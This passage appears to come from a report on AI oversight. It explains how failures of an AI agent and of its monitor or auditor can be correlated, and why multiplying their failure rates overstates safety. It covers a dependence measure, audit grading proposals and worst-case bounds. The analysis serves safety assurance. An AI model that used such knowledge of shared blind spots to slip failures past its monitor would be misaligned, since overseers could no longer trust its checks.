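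With these values, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal audit using the same family of model would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They assume that the auditor catches about 10% of the faults the agent missed and that the internal team reports 60% of what it catches. The calculation illustrates how high dependence would affect an audit, but it is not evidence that real audits perform this badly.

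### Claims of independence in safety arguments

A developer might hope to avoid these difficulties by multiplying the two failure rates and adding a safety margin. The trouble is knowing how large a margin to add. Bishop describes an experiment with programs for a nuclear reactor protection system in which researchers could switch individual faults on and off. For each pair of faults in different programs, they calculated

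D = P(both fail) / [P(A fails) × P(B fails)],

which is 1 if the failures are independent. Some pairs had values far above 1 and others far below.

Some of the high values came from faults that had almost nothing in common. In these programs, an output was true if any of several conditions was true, so a mistake in one condition had no effect unless all the others were false. Faults in two programs could therefore cause failures only on the same small set of inputs. If the other conditions are all false on 1% of inputs, D is about 100, even when the errors are unrelated. Something similar could happen if an agent miscounts leap years and its monitor doesn't check dates. These weaknesses differ, but both matter only on tasks that involve dates.

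Littlewood and colleagues report that the civil aviation guidelines of the time allowed a manufacturer to cite software diversity in support of safety but required it to show the specific benefit. The certification of Airbus aircraft did not rely on their diverse flight control software.

Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 2026 British government toolkit that calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" without saying how independent they must be. They propose that audit reports separately grade who controls the auditor, what technology it shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence, with the lowest grade determining the overall result. If a company doesn't disclose which model the auditor uses, the audit can receive at most the second-lowest of four grades for technology. The grades make assumptions about the auditor's dependence explicit, but they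 do not measure how many failures it misses.

Anthropic's comparison of its command classifier with paid testers measured dependence between two monitors, not between a monitor and the agent it supervises. A safety argument for a monitored agent needs a count of the agent's own failures that its monitor missed. It also needs the number of real failures tested, where they came from, and how they were identified as failures.

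Without such a count, a developer can state a range. If a model fails on 1% of tasks and its monitor misses 1% of failures in a general test, multiplying the rates gives one undetected failure in 10,000 tasks. The actual number could be anywhere from 0 to 100 in 10,000. The upper limit is the model's failure rate. A developer who needs a figure that assumes nothing about dependence has to use that limit, which means assuming the monitor catches no failures.
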